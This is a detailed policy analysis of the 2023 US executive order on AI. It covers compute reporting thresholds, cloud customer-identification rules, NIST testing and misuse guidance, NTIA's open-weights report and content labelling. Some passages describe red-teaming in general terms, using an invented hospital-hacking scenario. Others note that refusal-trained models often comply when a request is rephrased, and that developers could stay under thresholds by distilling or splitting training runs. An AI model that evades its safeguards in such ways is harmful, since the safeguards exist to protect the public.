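OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after training it with about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found it disappointing, and a data analyst at Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released that summer, used less compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5, so if these estimates are right, the main run for OpenAI's flagship model was well below 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 and was not markedly better.

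One reason is that developers keep improving their algorithms, so they need less compute to get the same performance. Heim and Koessler foresaw this, but they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the developer rewards it for good answers, brought a faster change. Developers found that they could use it to teach a model to reason at length, and for a time the gains took a tiny fraction of the computation that a larger main run would have needed. They then scaled it up so quickly that by late 2025 the computation it used was becoming comparable to the main run's. This undercuts Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving later training out of the count, and it makes BIS's decision to include it look wise.

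Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways a developer could stay below a threshold with a comparable model. Whoever trained the large model would have had to report it, which is enough if the same company made both models. If a competitor did the distilling, officials would know about the large model but not the copy.

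Finally, a finished model can do better if it uses more compute on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. It also compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

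*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes instead using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to answer questions. This might track ability better, but it loses the original measure's main advantage, which is that it can be estimated before training. Nobody knows at that point how much compute users will later devote to each answer, and the amount can vary by question.

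Testing models directly for dangerous abilities avoids the need to use computing power as a proxy. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 took a step in this direction by calling for a government benchmark of what models can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a sturdier foundation than Biden's approach. But a benchmark requires a model to test, so officials can't use it to learn about a training run months before it starts.

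The 2025 reversal may also be less significant than it seems. Transformer attributes it partly to a shortage of chips, and Epoch AI's researchers expected the largest training runs to start growing again. Even so, the OpenAI case is a serious failure for a rule that applies a threshold only to the model. The cluster threshold would have reduced the problem, since BIS intended cluster owners who also developed dual-use foundation models to answer the same questions about those models. A developer that rented its computing could still have avoided the questions.

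### How many models crossed the lines

Nobody had publicly reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26. It was released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order, though xAI presumably did much of the training while the order was still in force. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two public models above the threshold in April 2025.

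Epoch AI's itemized list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and only two above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI guesses that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 operations but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run but gives no new total.

The real number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* warns that even its "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Reports to BIS would have given the government the actual figures.

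The biology threshold of 10^23 operations worked differently from the general one, because models soon passed it. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model, in June 2024 and said training it took about 10^24 operations, ten times the limit. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25.

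At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost only about $69,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The lower threshold would therefore have covered very different developers from the giant companies above 10^26. Its reach also depended on what training "primarily" on biological sequence data meant. A model trained on 60% ordinary text and 40% DNA would have fallen under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. BIS left biology models out of its proposed rule and planned a separate survey for them.

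### Forecasts and a threshold that moves

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run in each future year from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was in the past, with adjustments for competition. The count includes only notable, publicly known models, and versions built on the same main training run count as one model.

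Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI. They estimate how much of it will go into training each year, divide that among models of different sizes based on past patterns, and count how many models exceed each threshold.

| Forecast | Models above 10^26 | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative | about 10 | 2027 |
| Epoch AI, median | about 30 | 2027 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | about 80 | 2027 |
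| Kumar and Manning, 90% range | 45 to 148 | end of 2028 |
| Epoch AI, median | 235 | 2030 |

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The range is wide, but even its low end would mean far more work for a regulator than two models did.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. They expect this to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover GPT-4.5. In October 2023 it would have been about 2 × 10^24 and would have covered GPT-4, which Biden's drafters meant to leave out.

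Regulators can set a threshold relative to the largest training run only if they know that run's size, which companies may not want to disclose. Such a threshold also releases older models from oversight when someone trains a larger one, even if the older models could still help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold if algorithms improve, and to raise it if evidence shows that the covered models are harmless or if the burden on smaller companies grows.

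Section 4.2(b) gave Commerce the power to update the threshold, which would have let it weigh these reasons case by case. According to AGORA, Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a now-defunct export rule, also had an adjustable compute threshold for models. The update power and the export rule are both gone, but the fixed figure of 10^26 remains in use because state lawmakers copied it into their own AI laws.

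## What did the order ask of cloud companies with foreign customers?

The order called for American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked who their customers were. Neither became a binding requirement. The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 but apparently never finalized them. When the government acted on rented AI chips in November 2026, it used export controls instead.

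### The worry about rented computing

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a company that can't buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them over the internet.

The original concern was hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce proposal, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to other rented servers. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track customers' identities, so investigators can fail to identify them even after going to court.

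Trump tried to deal with this in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Department of Commerce (2021) asked for public comments that September and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when Biden signed his own order two years later. Biden's drafters kept Trump's plan and extended it to cover foreign resellers and AI training.

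### How an emergency becomes a power over contracts

Both orders relied on IEEPA and on the cyber emergency of 2015. IEEPA requires the emergency to involve an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit transactions under American jurisdiction that involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and can demand records and reports about them. A contract to rent servers to a foreign company is such a transaction, and section 4.2(e) of Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce use the president's IEEPA powers over these contracts.

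This legal route limited the cloud provisions in two ways. They covered only foreign customers, because IEEPA gives the president no similar power over a contract between two American companies. They also covered only models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", because the emergency was about cyber attacks. As written, they did not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was useless to a hacker.

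### Two separate duties

Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. Each report would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to their American supplier, which would pass it on to Commerce. A reseller that refused would lose the right to resell the service.

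Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters also applied to cloud providers' reports. A domestic developer had to report any model above the first threshold, whatever machines it used, but a cloud provider had to report a foreign customer's model only if it was also trained on a cluster above the second threshold in a single data center. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided being reported by splitting a run between two sites, at least until Commerce changed the conditions.

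Section 4.2(d) covered a much larger group. Commerce had 180 days to propose rules making foreign resellers verify every foreign person who opened an account, even someone who only wanted to host a small website. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, resellers had to keep these records securely:

- the customer's name and address;
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
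- the email address and telephone details that the reseller used to verify the customer;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses, which identify devices or connections on a network, from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access.

### What Commerce proposed

BIS filed its proposal on 26 January 2024, the same day it sent its survey to AI developers, and the official text was published on 29 January. The proposal combined the tasks from both presidents' orders, so American providers would have had to check their own foreign customers and make their resellers do the same.

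Each provider would write a customer identification program, a document setting out how it collects and verifies customers' details. It could choose methods to suit its size and risks, but it would have to reach a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was. It would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual with substantial control over the customer or a stake of at least 25% in it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify to Commerce every year that their programs were up to date.

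The definition of a provider was broad, covering any "U.S. person" offering IaaS, including American resellers and companies that offered only free trials. BIS counted proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users, but not companies that only register domain names. BIS left out American companies' foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would go beyond Trump's 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's service would presumably still have counted as a foreign reseller.

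A provider had to report a training run if it had "knowledge" of one, a term BIS took from export law. Knowledge includes being aware that a run is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly with cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. The American company would have to report, as would a provider whose customer started with a smaller model and later decided to train a covered one.

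A run of this size would be hard to miss, since a provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but telling from outside whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions is harder. BIS wanted providers to describe the tools they used to detect training runs, but did not say how closely they had to look. It also left the technical conditions for covered models to later notices, so companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing exactly which models it would cover.

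Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would consider whether providers cooperated voluntarily with investigators. The exemption did not cover the AI reports.

The proposal also gave the Secretary two "special measures" from the 2021 order. Under one, the Secretary could ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons who used American cloud services for cyber attacks or supplied those services to attackers. Under the other, the Secretary could do the same for everyone in a country with a significant number of such people. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. BIS wrote in its introduction that measures would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule text gave providers at least 180 days to act. Training a large model was not itself a ground for either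 measure.

A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a willful violation, the maximum was a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The Defense Production Act, which the order used to require reports from domestic developers, allows a maximum of only a $10,000 fine and one year in prison.

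### One foreign customer

Suppose Commerce had put the rule into effect by 2025 without changing the order's figures, and a fictional Lisbon company called Tidewell wanted to train a model on an American cloud. Tidewell's founder owns 60% of the company, one investor owns 30%, and employees own the rest.

Tidewell applies for an account in March. The provider collects its business name, address, payment details and contact information, then does the same for the founder and the investor, who each own more than 25% of the company. It checks the company's registration papers and both owners' passports before opening the account. For the next few months, Tidewell runs small experiments. The provider logs the IP addresses Tidewell connects from but reports nothing.

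On 1 June, Tidewell signs a contract for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold, to start in August. The provider has until 16 June to report this to Commerce. The report must identify Tidewell and give the estimated number of operations, the planned dates and the type of chip. It must also describe how the trained weights will be protected and list any thefts of weights or source code in the past four years. The provider would have to ask Tidewell for some of this. If Commerce sends further questions on 1 July, the provider must answer by 16 July.

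Tidewell can begin training in August without waiting for approval. If it had bought its computing from a reseller in Madrid, the reseller would have had until 16 June to report to the American provider, and the provider until 1 July to forward the report to Commerce.

### The cost estimate and the objections

BIS estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule covered. The low figure assumes 25 providers, each with 100 new foreign accounts a year. The high figure also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services, and assumes 1,000 new accounts a year for each company.

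The low estimate is hard to believe. BIS allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time for each new account, at a cost of $39. A large provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million on these checks alone, or 14 times the low estimate for the whole industry. BIS also allowed 20 minutes for an AI training report, which seems optimistic for a document that includes four years of security incidents. BIS did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data, but it argued that cyber attacks are costly enough to justify the rule.

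The cloud industry objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" and warned that it would harm users around the world who value privacy and, ultimately, national security. The privacy complaint has some merit even for Americans, because a provider can't know that a customer is American without asking. BIS therefore expected providers to collect basic details from everyone and then verify only the foreign customers.

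The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, shared the government's goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the methods would not work. Some commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. This is a good objection to the part of the rule aimed at hackers, who can rent a cheap server with a stolen card and a false name. It is a weaker objection to the AI reporting requirement, because a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars. A customer spending that much has to negotiate a contract and pay with real money, though it could still use a shell company to hide its identity.

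Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the proposal's identity checks as an important step despite their limits. But they urged BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allies had agreed to matching rules. The delay seems right, because a foreign developer that didn't want to be reported could rent from a provider in another country, and the United States would lose both the business and the information.

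### From cloud reports to chip licenses

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's database of federal rules, showed no final version in February 2026, although the entry is incomplete. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instructions on AI training and foreign resellers but left his own 2021 order and the 2015 emergency in place, so Commerce could still have required American providers to check customers' identities.

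In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began requiring applicants for certain chip export licenses to list remote users who were based, or whose parent companies were based, in China, Russia or six other places. The company receiving the chips also had to screen its customers to keep out unauthorized ones.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also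 formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The order's cluster threshold was about 50,500 H100s.

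Under Biden's order, a cloud company would have filed the same report for a lab in London as for one in Beijing, and both labs could have kept training. The 2026 rule depends mainly on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. It also requires permission, which the order did not.

The newer rule covers a kind of business that the cloud proposal would probably have missed, because a Singaporean company that rents out its own chips abroad is neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on one such company, Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed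 the rule as an end to loopholes that China had used for years.

The rule's effect on a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is less clear. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said the rule targeted data centers in "third countries". Export controls also mainly govern goods that leave the United States. In June 2026, Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer had introduced the Cloud Security Act, a bill on American cloud companies. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the bill as letting providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Biden's order, by contrast, had called for compulsory reports on large training runs.

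## How were developers meant to test their models, and what of models anyone can download?

The order left developers to test their own models and told NIST to write guidance on how to do it. NIST published most of this guidance on 26 July 2024, the day it was due, but its guidelines on deliberate misuse of the most capable models apparently never got past a second draft. For models whose weights anyone can download, the Commerce Department advised Biden to monitor the risks and not to restrict releases.

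### What section 4.1 called for

Section 4.1(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave NIST 270 days to:

- add a companion on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) to its AI Risk Management Framework;
- add a companion on AI to its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer security holes;
- start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology;
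- write guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models.

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". According to the section, dedicated teams usually do this testing using an adversary's methods, and the flaws can include discriminatory answers and opportunities for misuse.

The order's definition of red-teaming doesn't specify whether the testers can work for the developer, how much time and access they need, or what result counts as a failure. Two employees who spent an afternoon provoking a chatbot and a group of virologists who spent six months doing so could both arguably claim to have red-teamed it. Developers had to give their results to the government, which could hardly compare them without a common testing method.

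The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing). At a minimum, the tools had to be able to detect whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than existing ones. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff can judge answers about bomb design that a private company may not have the clearance or knowledge to assess.

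### Guidance on generative AI and secure software

The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides risk management into four functions. An organization should govern (decide who is responsible for risks), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure those risks, and manage them by deciding which to reduce first. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

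The generative AI companion, AI 600-1, applies these functions to 12 risks, including false statements that sound confident, leaks of personal data, and help with weapons. NIST released a draft in April 2024 and the final version in July. The companion suggests more than 200 actions, and developers can choose which ones suit their products. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, these include setting up ways to stop a system from producing sexual images of children and making sure someone can switch the system off if necessary.

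The more technical security companion, SP 800-218A, is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It extends NIST's ordinary software advice to training data and model weights. It advises developers to check their data for signs of tampering before training and to restrict who can read or change the weights. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI* notes that the guidance also covers companies that build products on someone else's model and organizations that buy them.

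NIST also released Dioptra, free software that measures how much an attack degrades a model. For example, an image classifier might recognize 95% of road signs correctly, but only 60% after an attacker subtly alters the pictures. Dioptra lets a developer run this comparison and repeat it after adding a defense. Developers can use it to find out whether a model is fragile, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

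### From a threat to a release decision

NIST's AI 800-1 guidelines address models' dangerous abilities. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It sets seven objectives for developers: identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose these practices.

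To illustrate the fourth objective, measurement, suppose a company called Corvane plans a model that will be very good at writing code. Before training it, Corvane studies similar models already in use to see what they can do and how people misuse them. It then writes a "threat profile" in which a criminal gang with ordinary hacking skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network and hold its records for ransom. The profile lists each step of the attack and marks those the model would make easier.

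After training a model, Corvane starts with cheap automated tests. If these are inconclusive or suggest a danger, it runs more expensive ones. Its testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, because an attacker could do the same.

Corvane then hires a red team to attack a copy of a hospital network. NIST filled some of the gaps in the order's definition by advising that the team should have relevant expertise, a clear goal, a measure of success and no conflicting incentives. Corvane should also consider how independent the team is. If the gang would have more time or money than the testers, Corvane should make the testers' task easier or give them more help.

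Suppose the testers break in on 4 of 20 attempts with existing tools, 6 of 20 with the model and its safeguards, and 11 of 20 with the safeguards removed. (These numbers are made up.) NIST tells developers to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. Here, the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points with safeguards and by 35 without them. If Corvane keeps the model on its own servers, the 10-point increase is the better guide. If it publishes the weights, it should look at the 35-point increase, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

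Corvane should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after release. If the remaining risk is too high, it can add safeguards, test for longer, offer the model only to vetted security firms, or delay the release. But NIST doesn't say whether 10 points is too high, so Corvane has to judge that against its own "risk tolerance", and nobody checks its judgment.

### Too vague and too late

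Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, criticized the AI Risk Management Framework for recommending that companies define risk tolerances while giving little guidance on how to set or use them. Other industries have numerical limits. In U.S. aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year.

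Koessler and her colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for AI companies to depend on such figures yet. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are abilities that require extra protection once a model has them. AI 800-1 asks developers to match safeguards to capabilities, but lets each developer decide which capabilities need which safeguards. The lack of a numerical risk limit is easy to defend, but leaving this decision to each developer is less so, since NIST could have proposed some common thresholds.

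Companies had a different complaint. SIIA, a software trade group, said NIST should acknowledge how hard it is to measure misuse and label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. The second draft concedes much of this difficulty, warning that cheap tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm, that companies may lack weapons expertise, and that a model trained to refuse a request will often comply if the user rephrases it.

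NIST published the first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines in July 2024 and took comments until September. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes made after the agency heard from more than 70 experts. NIST added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, put more weight on marginal risk, and gave advice to cloud providers, app stores and others besides developers. It also adapted the guidelines for open models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which wants stronger safety rules, also praised the revision in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

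The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a way to report incidents so that people could track misuse after release. The second draft advises developers to share verified cases with incident databases and other companies.

The timing of NIST's guidance was a bigger problem than its wording. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and the comment period ran until 15 March. Without a final version, the order's interim list of four test subjects arguably remained the standard for developers' reports until the order ended.

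### What survived the revocation

The order never mentions the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which wrote AI 800-1. The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, and put it inside NIST. Section 4.1 gave its tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, so NIST could assign them to the new institute. AI 800-1 also cites the National AI Initiative Act (a statute) and the National Security Memorandum of October 2024 as sources of authority, so the institute could continue without the order. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

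NIST's guidance was voluntary, so the revocation did not release companies from any duty to follow it.

| Product | History | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final version January 2023 | Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change |
| AI 600-1, generative AI | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Apparently still NIST's guidance |
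| SP 800-218A, secure development | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Apparently still NIST's guidance, with newer security work alongside it |
| AI 800-1, misuse | Drafts July 2024 and January 2025 | Apparently never finalized |
| Dioptra | Released with the July 2024 guidance | No known replacement |

The newer work is mostly about cybersecurity. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that the renamed center was helping to write sets of security controls for different kinds of AI, including agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These documents overlap with SP 800-218A but do not replace AI 800-1's method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to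 release.

Section 11 was meant to spread the American approach abroad. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how to promote AI standards with allies and international standards bodies, using the Risk Management Framework as a guide. NIST published the plan in July 2024. The State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development had a year to write a playbook on applying the framework in development work.

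### The question of open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because removing them from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In 2023, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

Section 4.6 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on such releases and report to the President within 270 days, but it set no rule for them. The department had to ask about the risks of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits of open models for innovation and safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that could manage the risks while keeping the benefits. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises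 the President on communications policy. It opened the consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments (NTIA, 2024).

The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 30 July. It explains that the developer of an open model can't see how people use it or cut off those who misuse it. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, but the same privacy can help criminals avoid detection.

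NTIA counted a risk or benefit only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. It had to be greater than that from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models. For any policy that restricted weights, the risk or benefit also had to go beyond what was already possible with open models in circulation, because a ban can't recall them.

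This test for a ban is sensible but hard to meet. NTIA admitted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence to justify a restriction might emerge only after the dangerous model is available.

### What NTIA found

The evidence was strongest for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. People were already using open models to make these images in large numbers, and developers of closed models could block such requests more easily. But most of this evidence was about models outside the report's scope. NTIA read the order's "tens of billions of parameters" as at least 10 billion, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people used to make such images, has only 860 million.

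The size condition was also becoming a less reliable indicator of capability for text models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet, though it thought future models might. It considered the added risk of hacking unclear and expected the most significant near-term effect to be better phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords. Defenders could also adapt open models to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to another company.

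Open weights also had a mixed effect on competition. They let start-ups build products without paying to train a model, but do little to help them train a leading one. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, while a proposed national research computing program had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

Foreign militaries could also adapt American models, which would undercut the export controls on chips. But if other countries built on American models, the United States would have more influence over how the technology developed.

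### Monitor now, restrict later if necessary

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or actively promoting them. The main argument for restriction is that nobody can retrieve weights once they are released, so restriction works only before release. The arguments against it are that a ban would make it harder for outsiders to examine models, could push researchers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code.

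NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions or rule them out for the future. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the report for recognizing the benefits of open models.

Under NTIA's plan, officials would collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. An appendix illustrates this with a grid for weapons, based on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily they could buy the materials. The government would do nothing if making the weapon took a specialist with a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, but if a hobbyist could make it with materials from a local store, the government would consider restricting the models, the materials, or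 fine-tuning of closed models on dangerous data.

Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. They could use that time to test the closed model and decide what to do before the ability becomes available to everyone.

The plan depended on technical staff, access to closed models and agreed thresholds, which the government, by NTIA's own account, did not have. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) also highlighted NTIA's admission that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future open models.

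### Open models since 2025

In July 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, but this changed quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. By late 2026, the best open models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones.

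This strengthens NTIA's case against restricting American releases. A ban would no longer stop anyone from getting the most capable open models, and would leave foreign developers to supply everyone who wants one. Trump reached a similar position, and his AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models.

It also makes the other half of the advice more urgent. Officials would have only months to prepare, so they need to know about a dangerous ability almost as soon as a closed model has it. The order's reporting requirement would have given them developers' own test results, but it ended with the order. The government benchmark that Trump called for in June 2026 could provide some of the same information. No agency appears to have published the thresholds that NTIA wanted, so officials who found a dangerous ability would have to use some of those months to work out their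 response.

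## How was AI-made content to be labelled and detected?

Section 4.5 laid out steps leading to federal agencies labelling and authenticating their own digital content. The Commerce Department completed the first step, and NIST published a detailed report on the available techniques, but agencies apparently never received the labelling instructions. The order did not require private companies to label or watermark anything, though California, the European Union and China have since adopted rules that do.

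### The four steps

The order defines synthetic content as information, such as images, video, audio and text, that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. Section 4.5 covers the government's genuine content as well as synthetic content. For example, an agency might label an AI-made illustration and attach proof of origin to a real video of a Cabinet secretary, so that people could tell it from a fake.

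| Step | Task | Latest due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5(a) | Commerce reports to the White House on existing techniques | 26 June 2024 | Completed |
| 4.5(b) | Commerce develops guidance on these techniques | 23 December 2024 | Unclear |
| 4.5(c) | OMB tells agencies how to label and authenticate their content | 21 June 2025 | Apparently never issued |
| 4.5(d) | The council that writes federal purchasing rules considers changing them | None | No known change |

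The first deadline was 240 days after the signing, and the next two were each 180 days after the previous step. The tracker kept by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives the same dates. Biden left office four weeks after the second deadline and five months before the third. OMB's deadline would have fallen by inauguration day only if Commerce had finished its guidance by 24 July 2024, five months early.

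The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) confirms that NIST had submitted the first report by 26 July 2024. It is less clear whether Commerce completed the second step. NIST published the final version of AI 100-4, a public document, on 20 November 2024. The law firm Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) treats it as the report that section 4.5(a) called for. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* had described the draft of AI 100-4 as separate from that report.

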